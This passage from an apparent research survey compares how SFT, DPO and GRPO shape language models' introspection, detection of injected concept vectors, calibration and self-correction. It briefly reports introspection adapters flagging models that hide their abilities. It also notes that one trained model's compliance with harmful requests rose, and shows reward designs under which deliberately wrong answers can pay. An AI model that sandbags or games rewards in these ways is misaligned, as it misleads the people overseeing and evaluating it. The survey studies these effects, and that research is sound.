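The factor in front of the bracket sets how much each pair counts. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.05 when $\Delta=0$, where the model favours neither answer more than its reference copy does. It rises to about 0.088 when the margin favours the wrong answer by 20 ($\Delta=-20$), and falls to about 0.012 when it favours the right one by 20. If both answers have 300 tokens, a margin of 20 is a relative shift of only about 0.07 nats per token. This factor mainly changes how much pairs count relative to each other, since the AdamW optimiser that Macar and colleagues used rescales its updates and largely cancels any constant factor.

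At the first position where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same for both, so the $p_v$ terms cancel. If the chosen answer continues with B and the rejected one with A, the logits of A, B and C change in proportion to −1, +1 and 0, whereas SFT would have lowered the logit of C.

For GRPO, the gradient at the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

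where $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The original algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43, which gives advantages of about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. In Ai2's version, which skips that division, they are +0.75 and −0.25. Both sets sum to zero.

### What remains when shared content cancels

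Two answers to the same prompt have a good deal in common, such as topic, format and tone. Suppose that this contributes a part $g$ to both gradients, and that each answer also has a part of its own, $d_w$ or $d_l$. DPO's bracket is then

$$(g+d_w)-(g+d_l)=d_w-d_l.$$

GRPO also removes $g$, because its advantages sum to zero, but SFT keeps it. On this account, preference training works because it teaches the model only how good answers differ from bad ones.

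The runs on OLMo fit this explanation well. SFT on the chosen answers and SFT on the rejected answers scored −13.5 and −16.2 for detection, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score, as expected if SFT mostly teaches what the two sets of answers share. Standard and reversed DPO, which learn from the differences between the answers, scored 36 points apart.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, give a formal version of the idea. They describe what a model must learn to get from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to a better target $\pi^*$ as a distribution over answers,

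$$q(y)\propto\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

If the target differs only in being more likely to write safe sentences, $q$ is a distribution over safe sentences. They prove that when the preferences encode $q$, DPO's log ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target. In their construction, the chosen answers come from the reference model and the rejected ones from

$$\pi_l(y)\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}},$$

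which favours answers that the reference gives and the target would avoid. OLMo's pairs were not made this way, since other models wrote both answers. Dropping the reference model also made little difference to detection. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the result on OLMo, although the simpler point about subtraction applies to every loss that worked.

The harder problem is that the difference between a good and a bad answer about algebra has nothing to do with injected vectors. Training on any one of the eight data domains gave a positive score, so whatever helps must be common to better answers across subjects. One candidate is consistency with the context. Weak models stray from the question and contradict themselves, so learning to avoid their answers might strengthen whatever computation compares the current state with the preceding text. An injected concept also doesn't fit the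 preceding text. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training on pairs that differ in only one flaw, such as a contradiction in one set and a spelling mistake in another.

The source of the pairs also affects what a model learns from the difference. On the 7B model, Blank and colleagues found more sycophancy after DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone than after DPO on the judged pairs alone.

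DPO may simply have made OLMo better at most things, including this test. A more capable model might be better at following unusual instructions, such as a question about injected thoughts. Ettinger and colleagues compared the two objectives on a development version of the 7B Think model, using delta-learning pairs. The model's average benchmark score started at 70.3, then fell to 64.5 after SFT on the chosen answers or rose to 72.9 after DPO on the pairs. Benchmark scores for Macar and colleagues' short runs would show whether detection simply rose and fell with general ability.

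### Updates that depend on the model's own ranking

DPO gives the most weight to pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way relative to the reference copy, and $\Delta$ measures this change. At the start of training, a pair gets a weight of 0.05 whether the model strongly prefers the wrong answer or prefers the right one. The weighting therefore doesn't single out the model's own mistakes, so it is not a reason to think that DPO teaches the model about itself.

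The version without a reference model weights pairs by the model's actual ranking, and it scored +12.8, slightly below standard DPO. The margin loss, which uses the ranking more crudely, scored +14.3. If weighting by the model's own ranking were the cause, these changes should have affected the score more.

DPO and SFT both depend on the model's own predictions, as the three-token example shows, so this dependence doesn't distinguish them either. Other models wrote the preference pairs, so the training didn't compare OLMo's own outputs with each other. OLMo's probabilities affected only the size of each step, which the optimiser computes outside the network. The loss doesn't require the network to represent its own ranking in its activations.

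GRPO fits this account better, because what the model learns from a prompt depends on what it can already do. When the reward is either 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$.

### Suppressing wrong answers to teach a default

DPO's most obvious effect on OLMo was to stop false reports. Perhaps lowering the probability of plausible but wrong answers teaches a model not to assert things without support, so it answers "no" by default when it has no evidence of an injection. SFT on good answers never lowers the probability of a complete bad answer in this way.

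Suppression could also strengthen a default without teaching the model anything about evidence. Once the two answers have diverged, DPO lowers the probability of each token of the rejected answer in a context that the chosen answer doesn't share. Lowering the probability of token $b$ changes the logit of each token $v$ in proportion to $p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=b]$. With the probabilities from the earlier example, lowering C changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9, so the token that was already most likely gains most. A model that leaned slightly towards "no" might therefore come to say it more firmly.

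The reversed run counts against that purely mechanical version. It also trained the model away from one answer in every pair, yet it produced the worst score, so it matters which answers the training suppresses. The idea of a calibrated default fits the reversed run better, but many of the rejected answers came from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and may not resemble anything that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo would write. The weak result for safety data also counts against this idea.

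Even a perfectly calibrated default explains only the missing false positives, and not why an injection can override it.

### A policy that is also a judge

The mathematics of DPO suggests another possibility. A policy, in the language of RL, is the rule by which a model chooses its next token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that every policy also defines a reward model, if one scores an answer by its log probability:

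$$r_\pi(y)=\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If we ignore the reference model, DPO trains this score to be higher for the preferred answer $y_w$ than for the rejected answer $y_l$, by maximising $\log\sigma(r_\pi(y_w)-r_\pi(y_l))$. It therefore trains a model to evaluate answers as well as to write good ones. If the evaluation happens inside the network, the model might apply it to its own text and perhaps to its own state.

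This account predicts the results of both control runs. Shuffled pairs give the judge nothing to learn, and reversed pairs train it to prefer bad answers. But a base model or an SFT model is also a judge in this sense, though a less accurate one. The training software computes the score from the model's outputs by summing over many positions, so the network does not have to represent the total anywhere. Researchers could look for such a representation by training a probe for answer quality at each OLMo checkpoint, then checking whether the runs where the probe is most accurate also produce the models that detect injections best.

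*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also shows that the source of the answers can matter even when the loss stays the same. In a summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 26.2% of the time after SFT and 49.7% after ordinary DPO. In another run, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and a separately trained reward model picked the best and worst. DPO on those pairs, with the same loss, hyperparameters and number of steps as ordinary DPO, brought the win rate to 56.1%. The experiment measured summary quality, not self-monitoring, but it is a reason not to assume that DPO has the same internal effects on a model whether the answers are its own or come from other models.

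### Training answers that depend on the internal state

All four accounts have to explain how training on ordinary text could affect reports about injected vectors. The rival account starts from training in which the right answer depends on whether there was an injection. Let $x$ be the prompt, $s$ the injected state and $a$ the training answer. With $H$ for entropy, the lowest average loss available to a model that ignores $s$ is $H(a\mid x)$. For a model that reads $s$ perfectly, it is $H(a\mid x,s)$. The benefit of reading the state is therefore

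$$H(a\mid x)-H(a\mid x,s)=I(a;s\mid x).$$

If half of the trials contain an injection and the answer is yes or no, the benefit is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. If the model must identify which of ten sentences contains the injection, the benefit is $\log10\approx2.30$ nats. Ordinary SFT and DPO have no injections, so the benefit is zero. On this view, SFT on OLMo's chosen answers failed because those answers were unrelated to the model's state, not because the loss lacked contrast.

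There is good evidence that SFT can teach detection when the answers depend on the model's state. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) used SFT to train seven instruct models on injections of 500 concepts. The training data also included clean trials, random noise vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, detection in Qwen2.5 32B rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No model gave a false positive on clean trials. Results varied between models, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

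The models learned a quite specific ability. In Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by ten methods and compared them with the kind used in training. The model detected 64 to 96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the training kind was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It rejected random noise 94% of the time. The training data included noise vectors, which the model had probably learned to ignore, so it is unsurprising that it did not detect disturbances in general.

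Training seems to have redirected something the network already did. Different concept vectors turned towards a shared direction as they passed through the layers, with similarity rising from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last. A simple linear map predicted how each vector would change nearly as well before training (a similarity of 0.79 between predicted and actual vectors) as after it (0.83). But the direction predicted for the untrained model did not trigger reports in the trained one.

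Training the models to detect injections also had harmful side effects. Gemma's score on a set of school-level maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without an injection, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. The trained models were also easier to steer into wrong answers than the originals, so a model can report a disturbance without being able to correct for it.

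In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, using an ordinary SFT loss on the sentence number. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1B model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 3B model went from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. The gains depended heavily on the kind of injection used in training. Training on random noise brought the 1B model to only 14.9% and did not improve the larger two. Always injecting at the same layer gave 28.2%.

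Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to a task the models had not trained on, judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Since guessing would give 50%, this shows little more than that the model stopped favouring the wrong answer. The results at the best combination of layer and strength are better evidence of transfer, because accuracy there rose from 49.9% to 100%.

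These experiments refute the general claim that SFT cannot teach a model to report its internal state. They don't explain the OLMo result. Under the rival account, DPO on ordinary pairs should fail just as SFT did, but DPO scored +14.4 on such pairs, even though reading the state brought no benefit there. Either one of the four accounts is partly right, or DPO changed OLMo's default answer without improving its access to its own state.

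### Reports that follow the model's current behaviour

Training on self-descriptions has an obvious weakness. Researchers collect the descriptions before training, and training then changes the model, so it may learn to describe what it used to be. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They asked Qwen3 8B how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that the answer was A. They worked out the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and minimised

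$$-\log\pi_\theta(\text{explanation})+\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where the second term, computed on ordinary answers, keeps the model's behaviour close to the original's. Behaviour still drifted somewhat. On questions where the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. It had never trained on an explanation of that new behaviour. Without the KL term, the pattern reversed and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

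This loss has almost the same form as the one in the KL-penalized SFT run that scored −15.6 on OLMo. The main difference is what the answers were about, although the models and tests also differed.

One explanation is that as long as the training explanations mostly agree with what the model does, the model can easily predict them by reusing the computation that produces its behaviour. Evidence from the model's activations supports this. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another, the resulting changes in the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the KL term. They also varied how often the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%.

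That threshold isn't universal. Explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, yet a Qwen model trained on them still described itself better than it described Llama. It was 69% accurate about itself, compared with 88% after training on Qwen's own explanations. A sweep of learning rates also produced some evidence that agreement isn't the whole explanation.

Another experiment is evidence that the reports are not just memorised text. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its behaviour on normal ones. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, although it had never seen explanations for them. However, explaining its behaviour does not require the model to monitor its current state.

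A model can learn to describe itself without any self-descriptions in its training data. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices. Early in training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the preferences it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those revealed by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

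Atkinson and colleagues found that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by then, perhaps to where the network's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use it. Qwen3 14B did not learn to report the preferences when they trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. So accurate reports did not require a contrastive loss or training on answers about the model, but they did depend on where training stored the information. However, the preferences belonged to characters, and reporting them is closer to recalling something learned than to noticing a change in the current state.

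*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a simpler case. After SFT taught Qwen3 8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words, it could predict the first or second word of its answer. The test restricted the model's output to the 50 words used in training, so it may just have produced the word it associated with each question.

### Imitating other speakers' self-descriptions

The rival account can also explain why imitation might discourage self-monitoring. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* argues that when training text contains a statement about the speaker's own mind, the model gets credit for predicting what that speaker would say, so what the model could observe about itself is irrelevant and sometimes misleading. But under RL, checking its own state can increase the model's reward. A model that recognises that it doesn't know something can say so while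 reasoning and avoid a wrong answer, and the reward then reinforces the check.

In OLMo's SFT data, for instance, other models wrote most of the reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues removed those that named other developers and added 290 prompts about OLMo's identity to a set of about 2.25 million. These changes could correct the name, but they couldn't turn other models' remarks about what they remember or feel sure of into accurate descriptions of OLMo.

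Other models also wrote OLMo's preference pairs, so the same reasoning applies to them. It explains why SFT failed but not why DPO did better. DPO might have done better because it trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and so largely ignores borrowed phrases that describe the speaker in both.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two objectives in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known odd behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then used SFT to train a single small add-on to make every copy describe its own behaviour. Because the same question has a different right answer for each copy, the add-on can succeed only by using something in that copy's weights or activations. With SFT alone, the rate of correct descriptions of new behaviours rose with model size, from 37.7% for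 Qwen3 0.6B to 77.3% for Qwen3 14B.

The main models also went through a DPO stage to reduce invented reports. The add-on wrote several descriptions of each held-out copy, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. Descriptions that scored at least 7 became chosen answers, each paired with a rejected answer that scored at least two points lower. SFT taught the model what to report, and DPO was used to discourage false reports, much as it seems to have done in OLMo. Some false reports remained. The finished add-on claimed that models were hiding their abilities in 33.0% of responses about models that were doing so, and in 15.8% of responses about comparable models that were not.

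The reports may also depend partly on contrast with a familiar starting point. The add-on described a behaviour only 8 to 10% of the time when the original model already had it throughout the add-on's training, compared with 22 to 26% when Shenoy and colleagues introduced the same behaviours afterwards.

### Predictions for reinforcement learning without DPO

The accounts make different predictions about a model that goes straight from SFT to RL with ordinary rewards for maths, code and instruction-following.

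| Account | Predicted effect on reports of injected concepts |
|---|---|
| Shared content cancels | Detection appears, if the rewards separate good answers from bad ones |
| The model's own ranking matters | Detection at least as strong as under DPO, because the model compares its own answers |
| Suppressing wrong answers sets a default | False positives fall only if the reward makes unsupported claims costly |
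| The policy becomes a judge | Detection appears mainly when RL includes a KL penalty |
| Training answers must depend on the state | No detection, unless the reward scores reports about the state |

The prediction about defaults depends on the reward. If a checker gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", it favors guessing, because even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" always gets 0.

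The prediction about judging depends on a result from the theory of RL. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=R(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Its log ratio therefore ranks answers exactly as the reward does, so this policy is a judge in the same sense as one trained with DPO. Ai2's version of GRPO has no KL penalty, and nothing guarantees that its policy will rank answers it rarely samples.

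Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B Think model with SFT and RLVR but no DPO. Its average benchmark score was 71.9, compared with 72.7 for SFT and DPO and 74.1 for all three stages, but they did not test it for self-monitoring. A 32B model would be more informative, since OLMo's detection results come from that size. Researchers could run GRPO on the OLMo 3.1 32B SFT checkpoint twice, once with the real rewards and once with each group's rewards shuffled among its answers. Suppose only the real rewards produced detection, and injections shifted the model's answers about detection more than its answers to unrelated questions on which it was equally confident. Then training on ordinary tasks would be enough to improve self-monitoring. If neither run produced detection, the case for training directly on the model's internal states would be stronger.

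## How each objective affects a model's representation of its own errors

Unlike injected concepts, wrong answers occur in ordinary training, so any of the three objectives might change what a model represents about its mistakes.

Studies of this question measure three things: the error representation, which is the internal activity that predicts a wrong answer; the confidence the model expresses, either in words or through the probability it gives an answer; and whether the model corrects a wrong answer without being told it is wrong. Training can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a model could represent its errors accurately but never report them, or it could learn to express less confidence without distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones.

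### Two ways to be wrong about confidence

Researchers score confidence in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Expected calibration error asks whether the numbers themselves are right. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

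Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and faces equal numbers of each. If its confidence is 90% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, its calibration error is zero. If its confidence is 99% and 95%, the error is 0.22, but AUROC is the same because the easy questions still rank higher. Training can therefore make a model's calibration much worse without removing any information about its errors.

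Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that their larger pretrained models were well calibrated about their own answers. A model trained further with RL from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by a constant largely fixed this. The RL seems to have changed the scale of the model's confidence more than the information underlying it.

### Known and unknown names

Pretraining also leaves a model with some record of which subjects it knows about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse features to look for this record in Gemma 2 in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the base model, they found one feature that is active almost only on known names and another that is active almost only on unknown ones. The second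 feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

These features come from the base model, but they affect refusals in the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions. When they removed the feature's direction from the weights, refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was also very strong, since the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. Still, chat training appears to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The signal was more weakly connected to the model's explicit reports. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards yes even for unknown names.

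A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact needed to answer a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict wrong answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 just before the answer began. In ordinary text, it is active where something is undisclosed or still under investigation. They searched for these features only in chat models, so it is unclear whether this one existed before post-training.

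In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that recognising a name can determine whether the model answers a question. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers activated the suppressing features for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

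The same circuit may explain a naturally occurring mistake, in which the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active at the time, and the model recognized his name without knowing the answer. However, the circuit is only part of the mechanism, because activating the unknown-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

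This arrangement works like the gate features in Gemma's injection test, where evidence must suppress a default "no". The evidence is different, because a familiar name is part of the input, while an injection changes the model's state. But both cases suggest that pretraining supplies the evidence and post-training supplies the default. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport for Michael Batkin, so the default seems to belong to the Assistant's role. Neither the Gemma nor the Claude work shows which objective installs the default.

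### Imitating answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that SFT can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder gives the example of a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model never learned the answer in pretraining, training it to say "Solo" teaches it to answer when it doesn't know. The SFT target is the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

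The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* attributes the problem to a gap between the writer's knowledge and the model's. Suppose a writer knows 90% of the answers and says "I don't know" to the rest, while the model knows only 60%, all of which the writer also knows. A model that imitated the writer perfectly would say "I don't know" to the 10% of questions the writer couldn't answer and guess on the other 30% that it couldn't answer itself. As in the stock trader example, the model copies actions that depended on information it lacks.

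*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) directly tested the effect of unknown facts in SFT data by varying the share of training examples that contained them. The model learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to give false answers rose linearly as it learned them.

It is less clear that the model learns to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes the damage as forgetting. It trains a model on a mixture of well-known and unknown facts, then tests it on well-known facts left out of the training set. Because the model already knew these facts, its wrong answers can't be guesses about something it never knew. The facts may still be stored, though. *MoRFI* (2026) recovered facts using sparse features that track the share of unknown facts in the training data. Of the recovered facts, 72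 to 87% were also accessible to a model fine-tuned only on known facts, which suggests that training had blocked access to them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also reduces the problem.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those training answers are "I don't know", the model tends to say that. To do so only when a question is unfamiliar, it must have some signal of unfamiliarity. SFT can therefore teach a model to guess or to abstain, depending on the target answers. The same principle guided the researchers' experiments with RL and reward models.

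Even a model that makes things up can retain information about its errors. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies and then asked about people who were not in the training data. The models gave false answers with high confidence, but they were less confident than when they answered about people they had seen. Schulman's argument explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but it does not imply that the model has lost the signal it could have used to abstain.

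### Truth directions before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared internal representations of truth in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a truth direction for each model from the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. This direction was very similar in the base model, an SFT model and Meta's finished Instruct model. A probe built on the base model classified statements in the other two about as accurately as their own probes did, differing by less than four percentage points on six datasets. Steering these models with the base model's direction also worked almost as well as steering them with their own. The refusal direction, by contrast, changed a good deal.

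Du and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The SFT model was Ai2's Tülu 3 version, while Meta trained the Instruct model with its own recipe, so neither was trained from the other. Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons", which make the output distribution sharper or flatter without changing how the tokens rank, caused the models' different levels of confidence. These neurons were mostly the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain the difference.

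OLMo 3 allows a better comparison of stages. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the armed forces someone served in. The table gives their probe error (1 minus AUROC) with a million labelled examples.

| | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.111 | 0.096 |
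| OLMo 3 32B | 0.072 | 0.062 |

The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of one another, so the whole improvement was present after SFT. Post-training helped more with only 1,000 labels. With that few labels, DPO further reduced the 7B model's error, from 0.16 to 0.14, but did not help the 32B model. Pretraining made a much larger difference, reducing the 7B model's error from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.151 at the end of the first stage.

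These results make it unlikely that DPO or RL creates a general representation of truth in OLMo. But the statements came from researchers rather than the model, and a model may represent whether a statement is true without representing whether its own answer is true. Both studies are therefore only indirect evidence about how a model represents its own errors.

### Confidence after preference training

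Measurements of models' answers suggest that preference training often makes models overconfident. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checked its solutions by working backwards from the answer. It flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, but only 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the kind of reasoning in the preference pairs. The models also became more accurate, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Without a false positive rate, the lower figures could also mean that the model flags fewer solutions overall, whether right or wrong.

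Reward models, which score answers during RL from human feedback, may be one cause of overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that these models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. The paper also argues that instruction-tuned models are overconfident mainly when they assess their own answers.

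If the problem comes from the data, different pairs should be able to improve calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO on pairs of answers that have the same content, with the more appropriately confident one as the chosen answer. Everything the two answers share cancels in the DPO gradient, leaving the difference in confidence. The paper argues that GRPO is less suitable for long answers because each sampled answer makes different claims, and those differences outweigh the reward for good calibration.

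### The same data under SFT, DPO and GRPO

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct for 1,600 steps with each objective on material from the same seven benchmarks. On open-ended tasks, the model answered a question and then said whether its answer was correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" on these tasks, and as the probability of the chosen label on multiple-choice tasks.

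| | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Much of the difference in calibration follows directly from the losses. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, given what the model can tell about it, and $c$ the probability the model gives to "Yes". The training label is "Yes" with probability $p$, so the average SFT loss is

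$$-p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c),$$

which is lowest when $c=p$. SFT on these labels therefore trains the model to be calibrated. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is

$$cp+(1-c)(1-p)=(1-p)+c(2p-1).$$

This is highest at $c=1$ whenever $p$ is above one half, and at $c=0$ whenever it is below. A model that is 60% sure does best by always answering yes. For DPO, with the correct verdict as the chosen answer, the average loss is lowest when

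$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the log odds of "Yes". Xie and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, which multiplies the correct log odds by 20. If the model started out undecided, a 60% chance of being right would become a confidence of 99.97%. None of this requires the objectives to produce different internal error signals.

Xie and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Calibration error fell under all three objectives. AUROC fell only under DPO, and almost all of the drop came from one set of school-level maths problems, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. The average AUROC over the other six benchmarks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after.

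The rise in AUROC under SFT matters more for self-representation, because rescaling confidence alone would not improve the ranking. It also fits the earlier experiments in which models learned through SFT to report injections, since in both cases the right training answer depended on the model's own state or performance. However, Qwen3 4B had gone through RL before the experiment, so GRPO may have had less room to improve it. Xie and colleagues also measured only output probabilities, so their results can't distinguish whether SFT gave the model a better error signal or a better way to express the one it had.

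### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives the same reward for a right answer whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues changed this with a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The model states a confidence $c$ with each answer, and its reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. With $p=0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

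The squared penalty also avoids rewarding deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. If the penalty were instead the negative log of the probability the model gave to the outcome, an honest model with a $p=0.5$ chance of being correct would receive $0.5-\log 2\approx-0.19$ on average. It would get 0, a higher reward, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, an honest model's average reward is $p^2$, which is never negative and rises with accuracy.

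RLCR also rewards the model for using an error signal, whereas ordinary RLVR gives no reward for stating the right confidence. Under RLCR, a model that always states its average accuracy $\bar p$ as its confidence receives an average reward of $\bar p^2$, while one that states its probability $p$ of being correct on each question receives the average of $p^2$. The difference is the variance of $p$. If half of the questions have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, using the signal increases the average reward by 0.09 per question.

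*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that on-policy training learns only from confidence values that the model samples, which limits what the model can learn from this incentive. If the model gives 95% confidence in all eight answers in a group, the group contains no evidence that 60% would have received a higher reward. SFT does not have this limitation because its training targets can include confidence values that the model would not sample.

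### Correcting an answer

To correct itself, a model must both detect its errors and act on them. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SFT and RL on this task. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a maths problem, read a message that there might be an error in its solution, and tried again. The message was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
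|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 points |
| SFT on pairs of attempts | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.8 points |
| Multi-turn RL | 5.8% | 1.4% | +4.4 points |

Kumar and colleagues used SFT to train models on wrong attempts paired with right ones. They argue that this prepares a model for the errors in the collected data, which differ from the errors it makes after training. RL uses the model's current errors, but models trained with simple versions of it tended to give the best first answer they could and hardly revise it. Kumar and colleagues therefore first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then trained both with an extra reward for improvement between them.

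Most of the benefit came from not changing correct answers. As with the detection scores, only the part above zero is evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model could reach zero by always repeating its first answer. That part was 4.4 points for RL and 1.8 for SFT. This is good evidence that RL taught the model to revise more selectively, but it does not show that RL improved the underlying error signal.

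### Creating the signal or acting on it

Reasoning models seem to encode more information about their errors than they use. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes were accurate and well calibrated. The model often kept reasoning after a probe could detect that its answer was correct, so stopping it at that point saved a large share of its tokens.

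The signal was weaker in models without this kind of reasoning. RL may strengthen the signal, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. A model can also learn to reason at length through SFT on another model's reasoning, and long reasoning gives a probe more text from which to judge an answer.

A probe can outperform a model's answer without finding anything that is missing from the model's output. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) had models read a list that paired names with tasks and later recall one of the tasks. When Pythia 1.4B, a small base model, chose the wrong task at the end of pretraining, a probe still identified the right one in 225 of 272 cases. But in a separate test on errors, a probe that read the final activations did no better than one that read the model's output scores. Studies of correctness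 probes should therefore also report how well the model's output probabilities predict the same errors.

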